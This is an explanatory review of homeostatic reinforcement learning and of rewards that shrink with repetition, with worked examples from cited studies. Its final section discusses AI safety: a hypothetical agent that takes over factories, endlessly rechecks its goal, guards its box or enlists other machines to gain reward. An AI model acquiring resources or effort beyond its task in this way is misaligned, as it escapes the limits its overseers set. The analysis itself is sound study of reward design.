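In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent earns reward for getting closer to a target internal state, such as a full stomach or a charged battery. Once its stomach is full, another identical meal earns a negative reward. Potential-based shaping also rewards progress toward a target, but the potential usually rates the agent's position in its surroundings.

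The idea goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull, who proposed in 1943 that animals learn the actions that reduce their drives. In his theory, a need is a gap between the body's actual state and its ideal state, and the drive is the motivation that the need produces. Drive reduction dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but critics found cases it couldn't explain. Animals often eat before they run short of energy. Money, or a light that predicts food, can motivate behaviour without reducing any bodily need. Animals don't find food injected into a vein rewarding, even though it reduces a need. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) combines Hull's idea with reinforcement learning and proposes an explanation for each of these cases.

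### Reward as a fall in drive

The internal state H is a list of quantities that the body regulates, such as glucose, water and temperature. The set point H* is the ideal value of each. The drive measures how far the internal state is from the set point:

D(H) = ( Σ |h*(i) − h(i)|^n )^(1/m)

The sum runs over the needs, and the constants n and m determine the shape of the function. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

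r = D(H) − D(H + K)

For a single need with n = 4 and m = 2, the drive is D = x², where x is the deficit. The table shows the reward an agent gets for each unit of food.

| Deficit before | Deficit after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 16 | 9 | +7 |
| 3 | 2 | 9 | 4 | +5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 (one unit too many) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

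The reward for each unit declines gradually because D is the square of x. If D were |x|, each unit would earn 1 until the agent reached the set point, and the next would earn −1. Keramati and Gutkin choose n > m > 1 so that food is more rewarding to a hungrier agent.

The reward also rises and then falls as meals get larger. With a deficit of 3, a meal of three units gives a reward of 9, a meal of four units gives 8, and a meal of six units gives 0. Several older models multiply the size of the outcome by the level of deprivation, so in them a larger meal always gives a larger reward. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two accounts on slightly deprived animals, with outcomes large enough to overshoot the set point.

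As with a reward based on squared distance, the agent may stop short of its set point if fetching the last unit incurs a penalty larger than the reward of 1 it earns. If food comes only in pieces of two units, an agent with a deficit of 1 gains nothing by eating, because it would go from one unit short to one unit over.

### Maximising reward and minimising drive

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted drive. For any path that ends at the set point,

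sum of discounted rewards = D(start) − (1 − γ) · (sum of discounted drives)

The agent can't change its starting drive, so it can increase the left side only by reducing the sum of drives on the right. The table compares three paths from a deficit of 2, with D = x² and γ = 0.9.

| Path | Rewards | Discounted reward | Discounted drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat two units at once | 3, 1 | 3.90 | 1.0 |
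| Wait one step, then eat two units | 0, 3, 1 | 3.51 | 4.9 |
| Let the deficit grow to 3, then eat three units | −5, 5, 3, 1 | 2.66 | 13.4 |

Without discounting, all three paths earn 4, because the rewards form the same kind of telescoping sum as in reward shaping. The agent could let its deficit grow dangerously large without losing any total reward, provided it made up the deficit later. Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason for animals to discount future rewards.

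The argument is weaker for artificial agents, because a trainer can choose a different reward. Subtracting the drive itself at every step, for example, would give the three paths totals of −1, −5 and −14 without discounting.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, relate the homeostatic reward to reward shaping. If the potential is −D, the shaping reward is D(before) − γ·D(after), which doesn't change which policy is best. The homeostatic reward leaves out the γ, so it is lower by (1 − γ)·D(after) at each step. The agent prefers one path to another only because of this difference. At γ = 0.99, the difference is only 0.16 for a step that ends at a drive of 16, so a trainer who combines a need with other rewards could easily give the need too little weight.

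### Acting before a need arises

An agent at its set point may still have a reason to act. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up in advance.

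Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this with a simulated agent that could either start a warming response at the cue or do nothing. Warming up initially moves the agent away from its set point, which lowers its reward, but it makes the later drop in temperature smaller. The agent learned to warm up because the total discounted reward was higher.

The theory also predicts that an agent may work harder when each action earns less. In another simulation, each lever press delivered 1 gram of an outcome during the first hour and 0.125 grams during the second. After the change, the agent pressed in a burst, then settled at a higher rate than before because it needed more presses to stay near its set point.

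### How taste can override satiation

The body takes time to absorb food and water, yet animals learn from them immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assume that the brain estimates the effect of a meal from its taste and other sensations in the mouth. The reward depends on this estimate, but the need is met only once the body has received enough food or water.

They tested this idea against a 1969 experiment in which thirsty animals had learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then switched off the green key and added a yellow one. For one group, the yellow key delivered water to the mouth, and the animals pecked it more and more, then gradually stopped. For the other group, it delivered the same amount directly to the stomach, and the animals never took up pecking it. The simulated agents behaved the same way. In the first group, pecking rose because the agents were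 learning what the key did, and fell because they became sated.

When half the simulated water went to the mouth and half to the stomach, the agent pecked more slowly but stopped after the same total amount. This matches experiments in which satiation depended on the amount of water the animals received, not the route.

A reward that doesn't depend on the need can override satiation. To model very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a constant T to the reward for each meal. If the drive is the squared distance from the set point, each meal is one unit and T = 4, the first meal beyond the set point earns +3, the second +1 and the third −1, so the agent ends up two units too full. In general, an agent with this drive and meals of size K behaves as though its set point were T/(2K) higher. The same would happen if a trainer gave a fixed bonus for every meal to an agent whose rewards depend on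 a need.

### Several needs at once

An agent with more than one need can switch tasks without being told to. Suppose an agent is 4 units short of food and 2 units short of water, and its drive is the sum of the squared deficits. A unit of food earns a reward of 7, and a unit of water earns 3. After two units of food, both deficits are 2 and a unit of either resource earns 3, so the agent has reason to alternate between them. If the food and water are far apart, the effort and time each journey takes also matter, and the agent may do better to finish eating before it leaves.

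The root in Keramati and Gutkin's drive function gives the larger need even more priority. With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive for these two needs is the square root of x⁴ + y⁴. From the same starting deficits, the first unit of food gives a reward of 6.6 and the first unit of water only 0.5. Severe hunger makes water less rewarding, even though the agent is just as thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite similar effects in animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour and calcium deficiency reducing the appetite for phosphorus.

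### What the policy has to observe

A reward that depends on hunger produces an agent that stops eating when full only if the agent has information about its hunger. Suppose an agent starts each episode four units short of food and has eight steps. At each step, it can eat one unit or rest. The drive is x² and there is no discounting.

| Policy | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Observe the deficit, eat until it is zero, then rest | 16 |
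| Always eat | 0 |
| Eat with a probability of one half at every step | 14 |

An agent that can't observe its deficit and has no memory or clock can do no better than the third policy. The agent then earns almost the maximum reward, so its average reward gives little sign that it is as likely to eat when it is full as when it is starving. A trainer could find this problem by starting the agent at different levels of hunger and counting its meals.

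The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) notes that internal variables such as hunger must be part of the state the agent learns from. The trainer can supply all of them, or supply only the strongest drive and have the agent learn separate action values for each drive. An agent with memory could also infer its hunger by tracking its meals.

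The agent needs to observe its hunger level after training as well as during it. Even if it no longer receives rewards, the trained policy can use this input to stop eating when hunger reaches zero. If the developer removed the input, or if the sensor always reported a large deficit, the agent would keep eating.

### Habits and outcome devaluation

Animals sometimes keep doing what they have learned even after they no longer need the result. Psychologists distinguish habitual control, in which an action has become a learned response to a situation, from goal-directed control, in which the animal acts on what it expects the action to bring and what that outcome is worth now. The standard way to separate them is the outcome-devaluation test:

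1. An animal learns to press a lever for a particular food.
2. The experimenter makes that food less valuable, for example by letting the animal eat its fill of it or by pairing it with illness.
3. The animal gets access to the lever again, but pressing it now delivers nothing.

The animal's behaviour is goal-directed if it presses less than animals whose food kept its value, and habitual if it presses just as much. The lever delivers no food in the last step because the animal could otherwise learn from eating it that pressing is no longer worthwhile.

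A model-free agent stores a value for each action, whereas a model-based agent learns what each action leads to and calculates its value when choosing. For the water experiment, Keramati and Gutkin used a model-based agent that predicted how much water a peck would deliver, then calculated how much that water would reduce its current drive.

Suppose an agent learns that pressing a lever delivers one unit of food, and its food deficit is always 4 during training. The experimenter then feeds it until the deficit is zero. A model-based agent calculates a reward of −1 for another unit, so it doesn't press the lever. A model-free agent that doesn't observe its hunger has stored a reward of 7, so it keeps pressing.

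A model-free agent that observes its hunger could also stop pressing the lever when full, if it has pressed it when full before and learned that this reduces its reward. Stopping when full therefore does not prove goal-directed control. In a test for goal-directed control, the devaluation has to be new to the agent. The trainer could feed the agent to its set point for the first time, or change the set point, and watch what it does before it can learn from new rewards.

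In the maze experiments in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, model-free agents often failed when a barrier blocked their learned route. Model-based agents generally found better routes, but they had to explore extensively after the layout changed because their model was out of date. Devaluation changes the value of an outcome but not the route to it, so a model-based agent should be able to adjust without exploring.

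### Agents with simulated bodies

In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simplest simulations, each action raised or lowered a single internal variable by one unit. An agent that started 30 units from its set point, without knowing which action was better, never moved more than 40 units away from it in a million trials. Across 100,000 agents with 1,500 trials each, the largest deviation was 61 units. The agents rarely took many wrong steps in a row, and each wrong step made them less likely to repeat it. However, the task was easy because the agent could always correct a deviation without searching for food.

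The original theory also keeps the internal state fixed whenever the agent does nothing, so an agent that reached its set point would never need to act again. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021) identified this flaw in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*. They gave their agent an internal state that changes even when it does nothing, so that its needs return, and proved that maximising reward still minimises drive in continuous time.

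The agent moved around a two-dimensional area with four resources at fixed locations. It could walk, run, eat and sleep, and too much fatigue limited its actions. One neural network learned from scratch to predict how the agent's actions affected its body, and another learned to estimate future drive. After training, the agent's estimates of future drive were lower near whichever resource it lacked, which indicates that it had learned where to go for each need.

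Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, tested a simpler version with two resources and set points of 1 and 2. The agent began with very little of either, and its levels fell further while it explored. By 6,000 iterations, its level of the first resource was beginning to reach the set point. By 8,000, the second was approaching its own, and by 14,000 both had settled close to their set points. The agent then walked directly between the two resources and kept eating as its body used them up. The researchers present this as a proof of concept and deliberately left out standard techniques for improving learning.

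Other researchers have applied the theory with deep learning to harder control problems. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that learn from camera images and control many joints at once, and a version that works on a real robot. In one set of simulations, the agent learned to move its whole body even though the reward depended only on its internal state, because it had to move to reach food. Laurencon and colleagues reported in 2024 that, in an earlier experiment by Yoshida's group, simply rewarding an agent for capturing food did not produce homeostatic behaviour.

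In 2023, Dulberg and colleagues gave each need its own learner instead of training one agent on the total drive. The learners competed to choose the next action. In a corridor with food on the left and water on the right, a hunger learner might rate moving left at 5 and moving right at 0, while a thirst learner rates them at 0 and 3. If the agent adds the ratings, it goes left until its hunger has eased. Yoshida and colleagues report that this modular approach was more efficient in complex environments.

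The drive function determines how neatly a problem divides into modules. If the drive is a sum of squared deficits, the total reward is exactly the sum of the rewards for each need, and the learners can work separately. If the drive is a root of that sum, the reward for food also depends on thirst, so a learner that observes only hunger can't predict it correctly.

### Linking the needs of two agents

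A reward can also depend on another agent's need. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained an agent, the possessor, that controlled all the food for itself and a passive partner. Each agent's energy was either high or low. High energy had a 10% chance of turning low at each step, and only food could restore it. At each step, the possessor could eat or pass food to the partner. The episode ended early if either agent's energy stayed low for ten steps in a row.

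The researchers varied two things, whether the possessor could observe the partner's energy and whether the partner's drive counted in its reward. When it did count, the possessor's drive was

D = D(possessor) + 0.5 · D(partner)

To learn to share, the agent with the food needed a reward that depended on its partner's need. Observing that need was not enough. When the reward depended on the need but the agent couldn't observe its partner's energy, it passed food often, whether or not the partner needed it. Like an agent that eats without observing its own hunger, it couldn't tell when food was needed. When it could also observe the partner's energy, it passed food more selectively, when the partner was low on energy.

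In a harder version, the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions. It had to infer the partner's energy from an outward signal, five numbers that both agents' bodies produced in the same way. The possessor learned to decode the signal by practising on its own energy and signal. The table shows how many steps both agents survived, averaged over 20 runs with 95% confidence intervals.

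| What the possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's inferred need as an observation | 342 ± 36 | 295 ± 26 |
| Partner's inferred need in the reward | 2,147 ± 558 | 1,628 ± 795 |
| Both | 2,812 ± 368 | 1,182 ± 791 |

Including the partner's need in the reward again made the main difference. The benefit of also observing that need is less certain here, because the intervals for the two best results overlap. Unexpectedly, survival was also much longer when the reward used estimates of the partner's energy from an untrained decoder, even though those estimates were unreliable. Yoshida and Man did not find out why.

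### Choosing set points and drive functions

The theory describes how to turn a drive into a reward, but a designer still has to choose the drive. For animals, Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution has already chosen it. They interpret the drive as the negative logarithm of the probability of finding a member of the species in a given internal state, so common, healthy states have a low drive and rare ones a high drive. Yoshida and Man used this formula for their food-sharing agents but chose the probabilities themselves, assigning 95% to high energy and 5% to low energy, which gives drives of 0.05 and 3.00.

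Some needs of artificial agents have obvious physical counterparts. Moerland and colleagues compare a robot's energy level to blood sugar and its mechanical integrity to bodily health. But the systems they surveyed also modeled restlessness, which rises when a robot makes no progress, and loneliness, although nothing in a robot's hardware determines how much company is enough.

Even for physical needs, the choice of units can change an agent's priorities. Suppose the drive is a sum of squared deficits and an agent is 2 litres short of water. Drinking one litre reduces the drive by 3. If the designer measures water in half-litres instead, the deficit is 4 and the same drink reduces the drive by 12, while the reward for food stays the same. Designers can correct for this by weighting each need, but then they have to choose the weights. Moerland and colleagues describe a method by Konidaris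 and Barto in which the agent adjusts the priorities as it learns and can give more weight to resources that are hard to obtain.

Keramati and Gutkin's drive function treats an excess as just as bad as a shortage of the same size. If a robot's set point were a battery charge of 80%, a full battery would be as undesirable as one at 60%. Keramati and Gutkin also assume that set points are fixed, but suggest that set points that shift with experience might help explain drug tolerance and obesity. An artificial agent whose set point rose after every meal might never become satiated.

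Abstract goals are even harder to express as internal needs. Keramati and Gutkin restrict their theory to rewards with a corresponding regulatory system in the body, and leave open how to extend it to social rewards and novelty. Yoshida and colleagues mention a proposal by Juechems and Summerfield that people's financial goals act as set points. The designer of an artificial agent would still have to choose the goal and how strongly the agent should respond to falling short of it. In both of their studies, Laurencon and colleagues write that defining functions to represent such needs is an unsolved problem for complex goals, and warn that an agent may fail to learn when it has too many internal variables to regulate.

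## Rewards that shrink with repetition

A reward can shrink each time an agent collects it, even if the agent has no internal need or set point. A berry patch yields less after each picking, and a second photograph of a field adds little to the first. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility.

### When each visit pays less

Moskovitz, Hromadka and colleagues (2023), in *A State Representation for Diminishing Rewards*, multiply a state's reward by a factor λ, between 0 and 1, after every visit. If r is the reward for the first visit and n is the number of earlier visits in the episode, the next visit pays

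λ^n · r

With λ = 0.5, a reward that starts at 8 halves each time the agent collects it, giving 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, and an agent that stayed forever would collect a total of 16. At λ = 1 the reward never shrinks, and at λ = 0 the agent receives it only once.

A reward that shrinks with repetition depends on the agent's history, so the same cell might give a reward of 8 or 1. At γ = 0.9, an ordinary value estimate that assumes a constant reward of 8 gives a value of 80 for staying in the cell forever, but the true value is about 14.5. The agent could treat its visit counts as part of the state, but with 20 cells and counts from 0 to 4 there would be about 95 trillion combinations.

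The usual way of calculating values, which adds the current reward to the value of the next state, also fails when rewards diminish. Moskovitz and colleagues prove that these two numbers are not enough. Suppose an agent collects 8 in a cell and moves to a neighbouring cell. From there, one policy returns to the first cell, where the reward has dropped to 4, and another goes on to a different cell with a reward of 8. If we ignore discounting and earlier visits, the neighbouring cell has a value of 8 under both policies. But the total reward is 8 + 4 = 12 under the first policy and 8 + 8 = 16 under the second. To distinguish them, the calculation must also include where the future reward comes from.

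The λ representation, Φ, stores this information. For each pair of states, Φ(s, s′) is the number of future visits to s′ that the agent can expect from s, with later visits counting less because of both discounting and repetition. It follows the rule

Φ(s, s′) = 1 + γλ · E[Φ(next state, s′)] if s and s′ are the same state

Φ(s, s′) = γ · E[Φ(next state, s′)] otherwise

The factor λ appears only when the agent is in s′, because each visit to s′ reduces the reward for every later visit. To get the value of s, the agent multiplies each Φ(s, s′) by the reward of s′ and sums the results. In the example, the policy that returns has Φ = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the first cell, which gives the correct value of 12.

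The representation covers only future visits, so the agent also needs information about how much each reward has already shrunk. Even then, a wrong λ can lead to bad choices. In an example from Moskovitz and colleagues, the agent starts in the middle of three states in a row, with a reward of 10 on the left that disappears after one visit and a permanent reward of 6 on the right. An agent that treats both rewards as permanent goes left, then has to return through the middle, so its first two steps earn 10 + 0 = 10. An agent with the correct λ goes right and earns 6 + 5.94 = 11.94 at γ = 0.99. After that, both agents earn the reward on the right at every step.

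### Leaving a depleted patch

In the experiments, agents moved through small buildings where most rewards halved with each visit. In a two-room building, agents that learned with the correct λ of 0.5 earned more than agents that assumed 0 or 1. This held for both a tabular method and a neural network, though each setting had only three runs. In a four-room building, agents combined four existing policies, one for reaching each room. They stayed too long at each reward if they assumed too high a λ, and left too early if they assumed too low a λ. Agents that had only camera images also did best with the correct λ.

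Biologists study the same decision in foraging animals. According to the marginal value theorem, an animal should leave a patch of food when the reward there falls to the average for the whole environment. Suppose every patch gives rewards of 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on, one per step, and reaching a new patch takes three steps without reward. An agent that leaves after one reward averages 2 per step, after two 2.4, and after three 2.33, so it should leave after two. If reaching a new patch takes ten steps, it should leave after three. The agent leaves while the current patch still gives a positive reward because it can get more by moving on.

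Agents trained with a version of the λ representation left at roughly the times the theorem predicts. They could also learn λ by comparing successive rewards while they stayed in one place. Unless rewards recovered, an agent would eventually use up all the rewards in its environment. The main experiments avoided this by restoring the rewards at the start of each episode.

### Rewards for a set of visited states

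Visiting one place can also reduce the reward for visiting a similar one nearby. If a drone photographs ten hectares and its next picture overlaps the first by six, the second picture adds only four. A reward for a set of visited states is submodular if adding a state to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it:

F(A ∪ {v}) − F(A) ≥ F(B ∪ {v}) − F(B), where B contains all of A

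*Submodular Reinforcement Learning* (Prajapat, Mutný and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under a standard assumption about computational complexity, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible reward on every problem where rewards shrink with repetition. The paper therefore proposes a greedy method, SubPO, that replaces the reward at each step with the marginal gain, which is the amount the new state adds to the worth of the set of states already visited. These gains sum to the worth of the whole set, and an ordinary policy-gradient update can use them. In simpler cases, where every state always adds at least 30% of what it would add alone, a policy with separate weights for each state is guaranteed to reach at least 30% of the best possible reward.

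The researchers compared SubPO with standard training that rewarded each state as if it were the first visit. In several tasks, the constant reward caused a behavioural stall:

- A simulated drone surveying gorilla nests stayed over one area with many nests.
- A racing car that earned reward for the track it could see remained almost stationary at the start.
- A four-legged robot that earned reward for covering ground learned to stand still.

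When rewarded for marginal gains, the drone covered more nests, the car learned to drive round a track with 13 turns, and the robot explored. The agents kept moving because staying in one place soon earned no reward.

Agents still need memory when rewards shrink with repetition. In a building with two rooms joined by a corridor, a policy that observed only its current state mostly explored one side, while a policy with access to its history learned to explore the other room as well. In another task, agents had to collect a fixed number of each kind of fruit, and extra pieces earned nothing. The policy with memory also did better in this task, though only slightly.

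*Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes a later method by De Santi and colleagues that turns the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement-learning problems. It also covers rewards where states add more together than alone.

### Rewards that recover with rest

A listener may tire of a song but enjoy it again after a break. Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues (2020), in *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects*, model this as a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms. After its first use, each arm has a satiation level S. Leaving out random noise, this changes at every step:

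S ← q·(S + 1) if the agent chose the arm

S ← q·S if it chose another

The arm gives a reward of b − c·S, where b is its reward when fresh, S is its current satiation, and c is how strongly satiation lowers the reward. A share q of the satiation remains after each step. With b = 10, c = 4 and q = 0.5, repeated choices give rewards of 10, 8, 7 and 6.5, approaching 6. From 6, the reward recovers to 8 after one step of rest and 9 after two.

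If all arms have the same properties, the best policy is to cycle through them. Choosing the arm with the highest current reward produces the same cycle, so the agent doesn't have to plan ahead or know the values of b, c and q.

When the arms differ, choosing the highest immediate reward can be a mistake. Suppose an agent chooses three times between arm A, which pays 1 when fresh, and arm B, which pays 1.75 when fresh, and both have q = 0.5 and c = 1. Choosing B every time earns 1.75 + 1.25 + 1 = 4. Choosing B, A, B earns 1.75 + 1 + 1.5 = 4.25, because switching to A while B still pays more gives B time to recover.

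The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of choices. In a test with five arms and 30 choices, finding the best sequence took 1,610 seconds. Planning in blocks of up to 15 choices took less than 2 seconds and earned a similar reward. When the agent doesn't know how quickly arms satiate and recover, Liu and colleagues have it choose each arm many times in a row, estimate these properties and then plan. Their model treats the arms as independent, so eating at one pizzeria doesn't reduce the reward for eating at another.

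### Making strong agents less greedy

Diminishing rewards can also leave more resources for other agents. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Designing Non-greedy Reinforcement Learning Agents with Diminishing Reward Shaping*, multiply an agent's reward by a factor that depends on how much it has earned recently. In one version the factor is

e^(−I/τ)

where I is the agent's total reward over the last few steps and τ sets how slowly the reward fades. With τ = 2, four apples in quick succession pay 1, 0.61, 0.37 and 0.22. Each agent observes its own recent total but doesn't need to know what the others have earned. Unlike potential-based shaping, this deliberately changes which policy is best.

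In the Gathering game, two agents collected apples on a 5×5 grid, and the stronger agent could move twice as fast. In Hunter Prey, agents chased a single target that reappeared elsewhere after each capture. With diminishing rewards, the weaker agent got more, though the stronger one kept an advantage. The researchers saw similar results in Gathering with three agents. They recommend a step function, which gives the full reward up to a threshold and nothing above it, because it worked over a wider range of settings than an exponential function.

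The effect depended on how quickly apples reappeared. The stronger agent left more for the weaker one when apples were plentiful, but barely changed its behaviour when they were scarce. This is probably because an agent that rarely finds an apple has a low recent total, so it still receives nearly the full reward for the next one. Agents that collected less eagerly also tended to obtain fewer apples in total, because a new apple appeared only after an agent had eaten the old one.

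### Novelty bonuses that wear off

When the task reward is rare, trainers often add a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. A simple version pays

β / √N(s)

where N(s) counts visits to state s over the whole of training and β sets the size of the bonus. With β = 1, the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. This declines much more slowly than a reward that halves at each visit. A hundred visits pay about 18.6 in total, while a reward that starts at 1 and halves each time never pays more than 2. The bonus is supposed to fade, so that eventually only the task reward matters.

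But the agent can stop exploring a path before it finds the goal. Suppose it has often explored the first 30 cells of a corridor, and their bonuses are almost gone. A new cell beyond them gives a bonus of 1, but with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, that bonus is worth only about 0.04 from the entrance. A nearby cell that the agent has visited 100 times still gives 0.1, so the agent goes there instead and may never reach the goal at the end of the corridor.

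One remedy is to reset the counts at the start of each episode. The agent then earns the bonus again on its first visit to each familiar cell, which gives it a reason to cross those cells to reach the unexplored part. However, because the bonus returns every episode, it never fades over training and can keep competing with the task reward after the agent has found the goal.

Visit counts are of little use when an agent receives camera images, because it almost never sees exactly the same image twice. Trainers can instead use a second network that predicts what the agent will observe next, and give the agent a bonus equal to the prediction error. As the network learns, familiar places become predictable and their bonuses shrink.

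Random events stay unpredictable however much the network learns. If a light comes on with a probability of one half, the best prediction is 0.5, and the squared error is 0.25 every time. An agent rewarded for prediction error keeps earning 0.25 per step in front of this light, while the bonus for the rest of the building falls towards zero, so the agent may stay at the light. The usual example is a television that shows random pictures.

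The trainer can avoid this by rewarding a fall in the prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward, on average, for an error that stays at 0.25. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) notes that some curiosity-based methods reward changes in prediction error over time, and that agents can learn from them without any task reward. It also warns that such agents can spend too long learning to control their surroundings when a task reward is available.

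### Repeated solutions in language-model training

A reward that shrinks with repetition could restore the learning signal when every answer in a GRPO group is correct. Suppose a model gives eight correct answers to a geometry problem, six using algebra and two using a diagram. If the trainer divides each answer's reward of 1 by the square root of the number of answers that use the same method, each algebraic answer earns 0.41 and each diagram answer earns 0.71. After GRPO's normalisation, their advantages are −0.58 and +1.73.

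Because GRPO magnifies small differences in reward, such a bonus would keep driving updates until the model used the two methods equally often, rather than wearing off gradually. This would happen even if one method was much less reliable on other problems.

The evidence so far is discouraging. When Yang and colleagues added a score for unusual solutions on saturated maths problems, both of their models did worse than with plain GRPO. This may be partly because GRPO magnifies small differences. A bonus for variety could still help where training has narrowed the range of solutions, but it would improve success over many attempts more than the average score.

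### Measuring reward against expectations

People often get used to an improvement in their lives and then want more. Dubey and colleagues tested whether a similar kind of habituation could help an agent learn. They gave it a reward with three parts:

w₁·r + w₂·(r − Q(s, a)) + w₃·(r − ρ)

The first part is the task reward. The second compares this reward with the agent's current value estimate for the action, and the third compares it with a fixed aspiration level ρ. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each part counts.

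The agents searched for food in a 7×7 grid, and finding it gave a task reward of 1 per step. In the first environment, an agent could stay at the food. In the second, it moved to a random cell each time it reached the food. In the third, it could stay, but the food changed location every 1,250 steps. The table shows the average task reward each agent collected with the best settings the researchers found for it.

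| Environment | Task reward only | Expectation only | Aspiration only | Expectation and aspiration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves after each success | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes location | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

The aspiration level helps by penalizing empty cells. With ρ = 0.95, an empty cell gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent lowers its estimate of that cell's value and tries unvisited cells, whose estimates are still zero. The agent that received only the task reward had no such incentive and found food mostly by chance. It also had no novelty bonus and its value estimates started at zero, so the comparison exaggerates the advantage over a well-designed standard agent.

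Habituation helps an agent when the food moves. At γ = 0.99, an agent that receives only the task reward learns a value of 100 for staying at the food and takes a long time to lower it after the food has gone. With w₂ = w₃ = 1, w₁ = 0 and ρ = 0.95, the agent receives a reward of 1.05 on its first visit, but the value of staying settles at only 1.04. From then on, it receives about 0.01 for each step at the food and stays because its other options are worse. When the food disappears, the reward in that cell drops to −1.99, and the agent soon leaves to search elsewhere.

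Dubey and colleagues treat the combined reward as a simple measure of the agent's happiness. By that measure, the agents that collected the most food tended to be moderately unhappy. An agent with an aspiration level of −0.1 would be happier, since every empty cell would give it +0.1, but it would probably never find the food.

Too high an aspiration level can also stop an agent from reaching its target. In a 13×13 grid, an agent with only an aspiration level learned to avoid food after finding it many times. Each success sent it back to the start, where repeated negative rewards had made the value estimates very low. From the cell next to the food, its learned policy took three steps to reach it instead of one. Adding the expectation term prevented this, because an empty cell that the agent already expects to be bad gives a less negative reward. Lowering the aspiration level by 10% halfway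 through training also raised average food collected from 132 to 145.

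## Whether a satisfiable reward makes an agent stop

Some researchers propose giving AI agents goals that they can fully meet, because an agent that has enough gains nothing by taking more. For example, an agent that gets a reward of 1 for every paperclip it makes can always get more by taking over another factory, but an agent that gets its maximum reward for having exactly 100 paperclips has no reason to do so.

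*From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing* (Pihlakas, 2024) argues that an agent whose needs have a set point should learn not to be greedy, because too much food harms the body just as too little does. Bounded goals also lower the stakes, which weakens the incentive for extreme actions. Pihlakas expects this to reduce the effects of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. An agent with several bounded needs also can't make up for neglecting one by overdoing another, since food doesn't replace water. *Research agenda for training aligned AIs*, an online proposal, extends the idea to goals such as novelty, each with a comfortable target range, and predicts that AIs built this way will coexist without seeking unlimited power.

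An agent with a satisfiable reward should stop because it has enough of what the reward measures, even if the measurement is perfect. The case for capping a reward model's score, by contrast, depends on high scores being unreliable.

### Endless checking

An agent can rarely be certain that it has met its goal, so if it maximises the probability of having met it, it can still gain by checking again.

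Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for delivering a box of exactly 100 paperclips and 0 for any other number. After it fills the box, there is a 1% chance that the count is wrong. Each recount finds and corrects half of the remaining errors.

| Recounts so far | Probability that the box is right | Gain from one more recount |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.9975 | 0.00125 |
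| 3 | 0.99875 | 0.000625 |
| 10 | 0.99999 | 0.000005 |

The goal limits how many paperclips the agent tries to get, but not how much effort it puts into being sure it has them. The gain from recounting never reaches zero, so if recounting has no penalty, the best policy is to keep recounting until the deadline. The agent could gain a little more by buying better scales or guarding the box.

A small penalty for each recount makes the agent stop. If the penalty is 0.001, the agent recounts three times and then delivers the box, because a fourth recount would add only 0.000625. If the penalty is 0.0001, it recounts six times. Discounting has the same effect, because each recount delays the reward. At γ = 0.99 per recount, the delay lowers the reward's value by about 0.01, which is more than a recount would add, so the agent delivers the box at once.

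The penalty has to cover every resource the agent might use. If the trainer penalizes only the agent's own time, the agent could have a thousand other machines count the box. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential*, a forum post with a discussion, includes a reply to a related worry about an agent that builds walls. The reply is that wall-building is only a means to an end, and that an agent with many goals would waste resources by devoting too much to one of them. On this view, the agent's other needs act as the penalty on effort. This works while those needs are unmet, but an agent that has met all of them has no competing need to keep it from checking again.

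The objection applies mainly to agents that calculate the consequences of their actions. An agent that learns by trial and error would need very many attempts to learn that a tenth recount helps, because it prevents about one failure in 100,000 deliveries.

### Aiming for enough

Another answer is to build an agent that doesn't maximise at all. Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an aspiration level instead of the best possible outcome. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a simple satisficing rule for an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options. The agent picks the option with the highest value of

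(share of past choices that went to this option) × (its average reward − S)

where S is the aspiration level. Suppose option A has paid 0.7 on average over eight of ten choices, and option B has paid 0.9 over the other two. With S = 0.6, A scores 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and B scores 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, so the agent stays with A, although B looks better. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi proved that the rule always finds an option above the aspiration level if there is one. If S is set so that only the best option is good enough, the total loss from choosing worse options also stays finite.

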